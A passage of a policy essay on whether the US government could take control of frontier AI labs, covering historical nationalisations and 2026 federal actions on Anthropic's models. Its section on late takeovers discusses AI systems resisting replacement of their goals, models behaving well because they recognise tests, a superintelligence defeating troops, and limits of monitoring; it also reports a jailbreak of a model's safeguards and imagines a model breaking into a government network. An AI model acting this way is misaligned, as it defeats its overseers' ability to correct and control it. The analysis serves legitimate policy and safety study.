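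Tabarrok's main reason is that the same premises are true of electricity. It spread quickly, it gave the people who had it a huge advantage, and every tank and missile depends on it. But private inventors and companies developed it, and most of its production is still private. He makes the same point about steel, explosives, computing and the internet, where the government is a customer and often not the largest one.

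He thinks this works because a state only has to guard the last few steps of making a weapon and can leave the early steps open to everybody. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival that has both still can't build one without the right engineers and blueprints. Nuclear weapons are an outlier, because governments directly oversee an unusually large share of their supply chain.

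Tabarrok thinks that whether AGI will be more like electricity or the bomb depends on how much has to be added to a model before it is useful to an army. In 2024, models seemed to need a lot. He borrows an example from Aschenbrenner. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the problems in a test of real software engineering, but it solved 14 to 23 percent with Devin, a product that supplied the software it needed to work as an agent. If models need such additions and secret military information, the armed forces can buy the model and keep the additions to themselves. Tabarrok concedes that if AGI were a single system that could do any task on command, Aschenbrenner would be right and governments would fight hard to keep everyone else out.

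Later events fit the part about customers well, since neither the Pentagon's contracts nor the National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos required taking over a lab. They fit the comparison with a raw material less well, because when US officials restricted access to Fable 5, they were worried about a finished commercial model with no military additions.

One reader of Tabarrok's post objected that AI, unlike electricity, has a step that a government could easily block. Training a frontier model takes advanced chips and a data centre that might cost around $100 billion. If Washington keeps China from building one, China's obvious alternative is to steal the finished weights, which gives the US government a strong reason to guard the model itself. The reader also thought that keeping the additions secret would offer little protection, because the start-up he worked for had built effective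 ones with a few engineers in a few months. I find no good answer to this in Tabarrok's essay.

Tabarrok's argument also counts against a single secret project but not against heavy regulation. Private electricity companies work under such regulation, and AI companies could too, so Cheng and Katzke could accept nearly everything he wrote.

Officials might also take AGI seriously but hold back because they doubt they could run a lab. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argued in March 2026 that nationalising AI or slowing it down would make the United States lose the technological race. His argument was based on the government's organisational capacity, not ideology. Others, such as R Street, object to state control on free-market principle.

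### Why officials may not agree in time

In a discussion of Forethought's essay on whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a commenter told Herd that the evidence would be messy. The commenter doubted that the country would agree on three claims: that AGI could lead to an intelligence explosion, that such an explosion could let a single actor take over the world, and that this would be bad.

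A government that rejects any one of these claims has much less reason to hurry. Officials who doubt the intelligence explosion will expect years of warning, and those who doubt that one actor could take over will see an ordinary industry with a few large firms. Officials may also be less troubled by one actor taking over if they expect that actor to be their own government, so even the last claim, obvious as it sounds, could be disputed.

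Officials had mixed evidence at the end of November 2026. Those who wanted to act could point to Amodei, who asked for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Those who wanted to wait could point to Google, which had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and whose own Logan Kilpatrick had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". They could also cite Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

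Herd admitted in the same discussion that he might be overconfident. He thought visibility was the most questionable premise of his argument, but he doubted that a lab as leaky as OpenAI could hide human-level AI for long.

A report published on 5 November 2026 by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, suggests that outsiders' limited view into AI labs is a larger problem than it had seemed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models responsible had been built by Anthropic over the previous six months and not released. Outsiders learned this because Anthropic gave METR access, which a more secretive lab could have refused.

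Officials may also discount what the labs say about their future. In an older online discussion, one writer found it strange that companies could announce plans to build AGI and get almost no reaction, when announcing a private nuclear arsenal would certainly get one. He guessed that governments took the claims for marketing. A reader suggested that officials hear many such promises, including cities on Mars, cryptocurrencies that replace national money, and fusion power too cheap to meter. Another replied that governments do pay attention to the parts that already affect them, such as SpaceX's ordinary launches and the use of cryptocurrency to evade tax.

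If governments treat AI in the same way, they will respond to hacking and lost jobs but ignore superintelligence, so they will regulate how people use models but not what labs train. How much officials already foresee is an empirical question, and it is harder to dismiss talk of superintelligence as marketing now than when the labs had little to show.

Governments may also stay out because they expect no single company to pull ahead. If several labs stay roughly level, none of them can dominate the others, let alone the state. Amodei wrote that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

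But a small lead can grow. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could improve its algorithms much faster and gain a huge advantage over its rivals. Even if research only doubled in speed, a three-month lead would equal about six months of progress at the old rate. And if the labs can't control their systems, a close race doesn't make anyone safer, because several labs would reach the dangerous point at about the same time.

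### Why a late takeover may not give control

In 2026 a contributor to an AI safety forum argued that the US government might be unable to get useful work out of a lab it had seized if AI systems were already doing most of the lab's research. He was responding to fears that the government would seize superintelligence and use it badly. His argument rests on assumptions he considers unlikely, including that people will find a workable way to align superintelligence. He takes no position on whether the outcome would be good.

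Suppose a lab has handed most of its research to AI systems and doesn't trust the government. Its leaders can foresee that officials may try to give those systems new goals, so they have a reason to prepare. Once officials issued orders, they would need to know whether the research was really following those orders. Labs have much the same problem supervising their own systems, but they know them better. The government would need either people able and willing to check this or AI from another lab that was not too far behind.

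The problem could arise even in a lab that wanted to obey. The contributor thinks the AI systems doing the research would have a strong incentive to stop anybody from replacing their goals, because a system with new goals would no longer pursue the old ones. But he thinks some systems might be better than people at AI research yet too incoherent or short-sighted to notice a new goal or care about it, and officials could redirect those fairly easily.

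The amount of work to check makes all this harder. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper, attempts to estimate how much research output people would have to supervise and gives several reasons why supervision would be difficult. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and about 50 of these go to a human reviewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A person therefore looks at roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000, even though AI does not yet do most of the research. Government inspectors would probably have to rely on automated monitors too, and would first have to decide whose monitors to trust.

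METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how much access a willing lab can give an outsider. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR received information about training and computing power, saw results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report, and according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. A government could demand the full version, so the deletions matter more to the public than to officials. But METR still reported considerable uncertainty after spending eleven weeks on how fast the research was going, which is an easier question than who directs it.

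### What the state could still do

One reader of the forum argument replied that officials would put pressure on people, not machines. A president who wants the power of a new technology can threaten whoever holds it, and the reader did not expect Anthropic's employees to fight their own government. Such threats would work well while people still do the research, because a researcher who changes the plan also changes the result. Once AI does most of the research, an employee can pass on an order in good faith without knowing whether the systems have followed it. The reader also expected employees to train the values they wanted into their models beforehand, so that those values would outlast the takeover. That largely concedes the forum argument, since the state would have the staff's cooperation without controlling the research.

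Another reader thought the government could test the models in isolated military simulations. The contributor agreed that officials would care a lot about the results, but expected them to struggle to reach justified confidence in the models. Tests can expose a model that is incompetent or openly refuses, but they are much less informative about one that behaves well because it recognises the test.

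The state could also shut the lab down. One reader argued that if the lab's leaders told Washington their systems did not obey US law, the government would basically have to close it, by physically shutting down the data centres if necessary. He thought the president might not be able to do this alone, but could do it together with the rest of Washington. Officials could shut the lab down without understanding the AI's goals, though they would have to find the machines and any copies of the weights, which is difficult but a familiar kind of police work.

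A shutdown would remove the danger from that lab, but it would not give the government an AGI to use. The reader expected the lab to be liquidated and most of its research lost. Herd expects officials to want AGI mainly as a source of power, and for such officials a shutdown would be close to a defeat, so they might delay it even when nothing else would still work.

The same reader expected a more compliant lab to release AGI instead. If the leading American labs are only a few months apart, the government would lose little time by switching. Switching could give officials real control if people still did most of the research at the second lab, or if that lab had designed its systems from the start so that inspectors could check them. If AI did most of the research there too, officials would have more cooperative staff but no better way of knowing whether the systems obeyed. The threat of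 switching may be more useful than switching itself, because it gives a lab a reason to cooperate early.

Shutting a project down also becomes harder with time. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*, an essay about artificial superintelligence, describes a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. If the president sends troops to capture the data centres, the superintelligence can defeat them. If Congress orders DARPA to hand over control, DARPA can refuse. Nobody can test the assumption that a superintelligence could defeat an army, but if it is correct, government ownership would not prevent the seizure of power, since the government owns this project from the start.

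### How long the opportunity lasts

If both arguments hold, the state can gain useful control only after enough officials accept the danger and before AI does most of the research. In that time, it also has to pass rules, hire people and learn how the lab works. If it runs out of time, it may still be able to stop the lab for a while, but it will have trouble directing the research.

Anthropic reports that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. These figures are based on ratings by Claude models.

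In a favourable timeline, companies begin selling AI in late 2027 that can do many office jobs for weeks at a time but is poor at AI research. One reader of Tabarrok's post thought government control was more plausible in this case, because the economic effects would alarm politicians before the AI gave anyone a decisive advantage. By January 2028 the president and the leaders of Congress agree that the next step could be dangerous. They argue about a law for nine months, then require a licence for every large training run. Inspectors move into the labs that autumn and work beside human researchers, who can explain why they chose one method and rejected another. AI takes over most of the research in January 2030, which gives the state fifteen months after the argument ends to learn how to check the work while people are still doing it.

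In a worse scenario, a lab's internal models are doing most of its research by March 2028, which is when OpenAI hopes to have an AI system that can carry out research. The lab releases weaker models, so its public products seem to improve at about the usual rate. In September, one of the internal models breaks into a government network, and officials finally accept what the lab's critics have been telling them. They take over the building in October, and the staff cooperate fully. But officials were convinced six months after the models were already doing most of the research, so they had no chance to take control before that point. They can turn the machines off, in which case a competitor may reach the same point within a few months, or they can let the models continue the research and hope they follow instructions.

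The reader who preferred the first case feared something like the second, in which the first AI to alarm governments can already do research. By then, enough chips, code and models might have spread that removing the first developer would gain the government only about a year. Another reader, who expected state control, replied that taking over a project during takeoff is worse than controlling the computing power beforehand but better than doing nothing. That is reasonable, though a takeover might stop only one project.

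Governments could try to bring C forward. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants the government to get reports on how much of the research loop the labs have automated, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Being Against Handoverism*. Such reports would give officials at least a rough idea of how much time they had left, and in the worse timeline might have alerted them before March.

Governments could also try to delay R. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period would delay it somewhat, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's much shorter voluntary wait completely inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of recursive self-improvement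 before AI reached the level he fears. Anthropic's 14 days per model would then add at most 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add about 12 to 18 months. Much of that extra time would come after AI had taken over most of the research, when the state might still be able to stop a lab but could no longer be sure of directing it.

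## How the United States took over industries and technologies in the past

The US government has taken over private businesses more often than its free-market reputation suggests. In an extract on the history site Bunk, Thomas Hanna, who argues for more public ownership, lists takeovers from railways and telephones in the First World War to banks and carmakers in the 2000s, including hundreds of companies during and after the Second World War. Seven of the ten decades from the 1910s to the 2000s had at least one takeover. The list can't show how likely a takeover is, because it leaves out cases where officials saw a danger but left the owners alone, or tried to take control and failed.

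### The railways, 1917 to 1920

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and its railways soon struggled to carry the extra traffic. The railway companies set up a board to coordinate their trains and changed many of their practices, partly to avoid a government takeover, according to EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime*. But by December, suppliers still could not get war materials loaded and shipped, as the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* describes, and on 26 December President Wilson took control of the network. He used a power Congress had given him sixteen months earlier in an army spending law, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*.

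The government ran the railways, but shareholders still owned them. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, became director general. According to Financial History (2024), he understood that the government could not direct more than two million workers by itself, so he relied heavily on the companies' own organisations.

Congress settled the terms three months after the takeover, in the Federal Control Act (1918). Each company would receive up to its average annual operating income for the three years ending June 1917, and would get its property back in about the same condition. A company that rejected the offer could still receive up to 90 percent of the estimated amount while it argued its case before referees and then in court. The act gave the government extensive control without requiring it to buy any shares. The president could set fares, order a company to build new lines and stop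 it from raising its dividend, and anyone who knowingly obstructed federal control risked two years in prison.

The act also limited federal control to 21 months after the peace treaty and declared that it set no policy for the future. The owners got their railways back on 1 March 1920. Martorelli (2024) calls the takeover reasonably successful but controversial, and says the government did not repeat it in the Second World War. That is true of a takeover on this scale, but Franklin Roosevelt did seize the railways for about three weeks in the winter of 1943 to 1944 to head off a strike.

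### Radio and the founding of RCA

Radio is a better parallel to AI than the railways, because it was a new technology and part of the government wanted to own it before an emergency. In December 1916 the Navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to buy every commercial radio station in the country within two years. He argued that the government had to own the stations before the first hint of war. American Marconi, the largest operator and a subsidiary of a British company, led the opposition. Radio engineers helped, saying that government competition would stifle invention. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963), a chapter of an official naval history, recounts that Congress was still holding hearings when war came.

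The Navy took control of radio stations on 7 April 1917, the day after Congress declared war. It could act this quickly because a 1912 law already let the president take over stations in wartime. During the war the Navy also bought most of the coastal stations without asking Congress, and after the armistice Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress for a permanent monopoly. One congressman accused him of using public money to get what a House committee had refused him. Republicans had just won both houses, and in January 1919 the committee unanimously shelved the monopoly bill.

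The Navy then tried persuasion. British Marconi had offered General Electric about $3 million for 24 powerful transmitters, and naval officers feared the sale would give Britain control of long-distance radio. In April 1919 Admiral William Bullard and another officer, Stanford Hooper, visited the company in New York. Howeth's chapter *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (1963) describes appeals to patriotism and a message about President Wilson's personal interest, but no legal order. The directors dropped the sale, although the company had spent over $1 million developing the transmitter and had no other large buyer.

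General Electric then founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which bought out American Marconi that autumn. RCA's rules allowed only American directors, limited foreigners to 20 percent of voting shares and let the government take part in its affairs. Bullard attended 29 of 32 board meetings.

This is the closest historical match to the two officials in Herd's scenario, and it worked better than a sceptic might expect. The visit led General Electric to give up a valuable sale, and the industry changed owners. But General Electric benefited, since RCA got a near-monopoly of American long-distance radio, and the Navy did not gain lasting control over what the company did with the technology. Daniels would not sign the agreement his own officers had negotiated, because it seemed to create a monopoly, so General Electric went ahead without him. Within 30 months its chief negotiator,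 Owen Young, said he knew of no government department that could speak with authority on radio.

### Atomic energy, 1939 to 1946

Officials first heard about atomic energy several months before Einstein's letter. In March 1939 a Columbia University physicist telephoned the Navy and arranged for Enrico Fermi to brief it. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* reports that the Navy expressed interest and asked to be kept informed, but that nothing else came of it.

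The government responded to Einstein's warning with a committee and a little money. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Energy Department's official history, shows that for the next two years most of the work took place in university laboratories, and private foundations paid for most of it. The government imposed secrecy before it spent much money. In 1940 Vannevar Bush, who ran the new defence research committee, blocked further publication of articles on uranium.

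Bush needed evidence that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences, in May and July 1941, disappointed him because neither gave him reason to expect anything useful soon. Then a British committee sent a report estimating that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. In October Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible on research but not to start production. He approved going further in January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor.

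A specific and credible estimate had persuaded Bush, and largely persuaded the president, while the United States was still at peace, so the war was not the only reason for the change. But Europe had been at war for two years, and everybody involved feared a German bomb.

In March 1942, Army engineers began attending meetings of the atomic bomb project. Scientists had dominated the programme, but it became a construction effort. OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, says the scientists played a supporting role in that effort. After the war, many of them campaigned against a bill that would have given the military oversight of atomic policy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress set up a civilian commission instead.

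The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further than any other law discussed here. It made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all existing and future fissionable material in the country, and of every plant able to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Smaller research facilities could stay private. Section 11 revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. The act entitled owners to compensation in both cases. Congress ended government ownership of the material in 1964, according to US Code notes on CustomsMobile.

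### Takeovers under Republican presidents

By 1970 most American passenger trains were losing money, and in June the largest railway company, Penn Central, went bankrupt. In October Richard Nixon signed a law creating Amtrak, a federally controlled company that began running passenger trains in May 1971. The railways were mostly glad to get rid of their passenger trains. They paid Amtrak to take over the service, in amounts based on their past losses, whereas the government usually compensates owners when it takes over a business.

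George W. Bush presided over several takeovers. Two months after the September 2001 attacks, he signed a law that replaced private airport screeners with federal employees. The columnist Sirota (2009) calls this an effective nationalisation of the security firms.

The largest takeovers of his presidency came in the financial crisis of 2008. On 16 September, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve offered the insurer AIG a loan of up to $85 billion in return for a 79.9 percent stake. AIG had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage investments and was about to run out of cash. Its board accepted the same day, and the government chose a new chief executive. Shareholders received nothing for losing most of their company. The government sold its last AIG shares in December 2012 and reported a profit of about $23 billion on the whole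 rescue.

The takeover of General Motors took longer. Congress failed to agree on a rescue in December 2008, so George W. Bush lent the company money from a fund that Congress had created to stabilise the financial system. Barack Obama's administration then forced out the chief executive and put the company through bankruptcy, which left the Treasury with about 61 percent of the new firm and the old shareholders with almost nothing. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, having lost more than $10 billion on the rescue.

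Free-market politics therefore doesn't prevent state ownership, although it seems to affect when it happens. Republicans in Congress helped block a peacetime government monopoly on radio when private companies were willing to provide the service. But Republican presidents accepted state control of rail, insurance and car companies when the alternative was a collapse they thought would be too damaging to the country.

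AIG and General Motors needed the government's money within days or weeks, so they could hardly refuse its terms. An AI lab that has just listed at $2 trillion can refuse them, which weakens the comparison. If investors lost confidence and a lab could no longer pay for its computing power, the government would find it much easier to take a controlling stake.

### The failed attempt to restrict encryption

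Encryption is the clearest case of officials foreseeing a problem and failing to control it. In the late 1970s, the National Security Agency publicly warned that civilian research on codes could damage its work. For years it relied mainly on export law, which treated strong encryption as a munition.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, free software that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which they could export legally, and people overseas scanned it into their computers.

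In 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different method. It promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held the keys. Use of the chip was voluntary, and few people outside government wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get the encryption while bypassing the part that gave officials access. American software companies complained that export limits on encryption were losing them foreign sales to competitors with stronger products, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of those limits.

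The US government failed to control encryption because the software was easy to copy, foreigners could write it too, and companies had a commercial reason to resist. All of this applies to an AI model once its weights are public. It applies much less to training a frontier model, which needs a huge data centre that can't be copied like software.

### What set off the takeovers, and how long they lasted

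| Case | Trigger | Delay | Form of control | Compensation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Wartime congestion | 8 months from entry into the war | Federal operation, private ownership | Based on average earnings over three years | Back to the owners in March 1920 |
| Radio stations | Declaration of war | 1 day from the declaration, about 3 months from Daniels' request | Naval operation, then purchase of most coastal stations | Purchase price for stations the Navy bought | Congress rejected a monopoly in 1919; private operation resumed in 1920 |
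| RCA | Fear of British dominance | Weeks | Persuasion, limits on foreign ownership, an officer at board meetings | None from the state | Naval influence faded within about three years |
| Atomic energy | Fear of a German bomb, then war | 29 months from Einstein's letter to Roosevelt's approval | State project, then state ownership by law | Payment for private material and patents | Private ownership of material allowed from 1964 |
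| Passenger rail | Heavy losses and a bankruptcy | 4 months from the bankruptcy to the law | Federally controlled company | Railways paid to leave | Still running |
| Encryption | Fear of losing access to messages | About 14 years from public warnings to the Clipper chip | Export limits and a voluntary chip | None | Most limits gone by 2000 |
| AIG | Imminent bankruptcy | Days | 79.9 percent stake | None for the shareholders' lost stake | Last shares sold in 2012 |
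| General Motors | Collapse of sales and credit | Weeks for loans, about 7 months for ownership | About 61 percent stake | Practically none for old shareholders | Last shares sold in 2013 |

War or financial collapse came before nearly every successful takeover. Foresight alone achieved much less: Daniels had a clear plan for radio but could not get it through Congress, the National Security Agency worried about encryption for over a decade, and Einstein's letter led at first to $6,000 in funding. RCA is a partial exception, since officials acted on a threat that had not yet arrived, but they only had to persuade one company to sell to a different buyer. The government's 2025 stake in the chipmaker Intel, taken without a war or a general financial crisis, suggests that the pattern may be weakening.

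Foresight did matter in one respect, because the fastest takeovers relied on laws Congress had passed before the emergency. The Navy had its 1912 radio law, Wilson had the 1916 army law, and the Federal Reserve rescued AIG under a power dating from 1932. Officials who lacked a suitable law sometimes stretched another one, as Bush did for General Motors. This supports Herd's view that governments find legal grounds when they think a matter is urgent. Courts don't always accept those grounds, and the Supreme Court undid Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War.

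A war over Taiwan or a crash in technology shares could therefore lead the government to take over AI labs sooner than any argument about superintelligence would. A serious AI-enabled attack might do the same, just as the September 11 hijackings led the government to take over airport security. In all the past cases, the government survived the emergency with its powers intact and could respond afterwards, but an AI system capable of seizing power might not allow that.

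Most of the takeovers were temporary. The government gave up control of railways, insurance and car companies once private owners could run them again. It kept passenger trains, which no private company wanted, and airport screening, where the public would find another failure hard to forgive. Sometimes the government is slow to give up a business even when private investors want it. It took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and still controlled them sixteen years later, although they had returned to profit.

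Even a temporary takeover of an AI lab could be decisive. Federal control of the railways lasted 26 months, and railways were fundamentally the same at the end of it. If the government controlled a frontier lab for 26 months during a slow takeoff, that might cover the whole period in which people decided whom the first superintelligence would obey.

### How far AI resembles the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the most common comparison, but the United States had no atomic industry to take over in 1942, and this is the comparison's largest weakness. Private foundations had paid for much of the early physics, but nobody sold atomic energy, and no shareholders stood to lose from a government project. Roosevelt had to create an organisation, whereas a president who wanted an AI project would have to take an existing one from its owners or persuade them to give it up.

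That would also make compensation much harder. In 1946 few private citizens owned plutonium, so the promise to pay them cost little. The railway formula would not help much either, because Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold in a year, so an average of its past earnings would be almost useless for estimating its value. The 1918 act addressed this problem on a small scale by letting the president agree a different sum with any railway whose recent earnings were an unfair guide. The government and a lab worth more than a trillion dollars would probably disagree by hundreds of billions.

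The number of labs also matters. The country had only one atomic programme during the war, so the government did not have to merge rivals or worry that staff would leave for a competitor. If it took over one of five frontier AI labs, the other four would keep operating and could hire that lab's staff.

Ownership of fissionable material was also unusually easy to define and enforce, because uranium-235 is a physical substance that took enormous plants to separate. AI chips and data centres are fairly similar to those plants, but model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied easily. The act's exemption for facilities too small to make a bomb looks much like a modern threshold for computing power, though an AI threshold would need frequent revision as training methods improve.

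Several parts of the comparison hold. Fear that Germany would build the same weapon moved officials to act in 1941, and fear of China could do so now. A precise technical estimate from people the government trusted persuaded officials more than general warnings had, so a report that named a capability, a date and a cost might persuade officials today. The Atomic Energy Commission could declare new substances to be fissionable material, which immediately brought them under state ownership. Congress could give an agency a similar power over AI, so that each new kind of system would not require a new law.

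The way the state organised nuclear work is the part of that precedent that best applies to AI. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let private companies operate government-owned plants under contract, subject to frequent inspections and federal security rules. The joint venture between labs and government that Aschenbrenner envisions is much closer to this than to ordinary nationalisation, and it would let officials keep the engineers they could not replace.

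The comparison with nuclear weapons is least reassuring on timing. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which established government ownership of fissionable material, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The delay did little harm because the Army had controlled the bomb from the start. Private labs control AI now, so if Congress again waits until the technology has been shown to work, the system it wants to own will already be running in a company's data centre.

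## What Washington did in 2026 as the models grew more capable

In 2026 nearly all federal action on frontier AI came from the executive branch, and it began only after a company decided that one of its own models was too dangerous to sell to everybody. On his first day back in office, Trump had cancelled a Biden-era rule that required AI companies to give the government their safety-test results (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). By the end of June 2026, federal officials had taken one leading model off the market and were approving the customers for another.

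### Mythos, and an executive order that took two attempts

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would also get the model. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison, the company said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release models of similar ability once it had better safeguards.

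Anthropic was worried about hacking. According to Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), the company said Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, and that no major browser or operating system was free of them. Nobody had spotted some of these flaws for decades. Anthropic briefed the government but withheld the model on its own initiative, and the White House only later asked it not to add more customers. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the government, Anthropic said it would extend access to about 150 new organisations. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

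Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reports that Mythos also led officials to draft an executive order. Under the May draft, companies could have voluntarily submitted their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare.

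Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks opposed the draft and that OpenAI supported it. Trump rejected the scheme, which would have been voluntary for companies, apparently in part because some of their owners disliked it.

He signed a shorter version on 2 June. The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the following process:

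1. The National Security Agency tests models for hacking ability, using classified benchmarks, and its director decides which ones are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing falls into this category.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

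The 30 days come before a model's release to selected partners rather than to the public, so officials could see it well before ordinary users. But a company can decline to take part in any of this, and the order states that nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

The ban on licensing means only that the section itself creates no power to license models. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have under existing law, and the Commerce Department used one such authority within ten days.

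The order also defines dangerous models narrowly, by their hacking ability alone. A model that could do most of a lab's research, but was no better than its predecessors at breaking into computers, would fall outside the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes making systems follow human values, to AI security, which includes protecting them from attack. It adds that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers refused to join or 30 days proved too short. The order also provided no new money. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for information on software flaws, although the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for one in its 2027 budget.

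On 5 June Trump signed a separate national security memorandum. It directs the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to help companies secure their data centres. The memorandum supports Herd's expectation that governments will want AI as a source of power, though it treats the labs as suppliers.

### The order to cut off Fable 5

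Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. The US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned off both models for everyone.

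The Commerce Department's directive relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Giving a foreigner access to such technology can count as an export even inside the United States. An article on Mondaq describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive was a legal order, unlike the White House's request over Mythos, and Anthropic complied but objected.

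The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its older and weaker models.

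If this is right, the restriction did little to stop attackers, who could use another model. But this is a company's account of tests on its own product, and officials had given Anthropic no detailed explanation of their concern. Most outside experts seem to have sided with the company. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* describes a letter from security leaders urging the government to reverse the measures, and reports that export-control specialists doubted the government's authority to impose them.

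Pre-release testing also gave Anthropic little protection. The company had let the government examine the safeguards and had warned publicly that no safeguard was perfect, yet it still lost its main product three days after launch. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days.

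Anthropic had made concessions by then. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that officials lifted the licence requirement once they had security undertakings from the company. In its own post, the company promised to:

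- give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and assign its own engineers to work beside the government's testers;
- notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, meaning ways around a model's safeguards;
- provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research;
- help develop a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

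The government therefore got more from an 18-day restriction than the June order could have required from anyone, but none of the four commitments lets officials decide what Anthropic trains. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce". Relations were already poor because of the Pentagon's dispute with the company over military use.

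The ban on access by foreign employees could have affected training if it had lasted, because a lab with many foreign researchers might struggle to continue work on a model they could not legally use. Officials did not apply the ban to a model still in training, but it affected a lab's internal work more than any other measure in 2026.

The directive had much of its effect because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If labs build such controls, American customers would keep their access under a similar order, so a lab would lose less business and face less pressure to settle.

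### The delay of GPT-5.6

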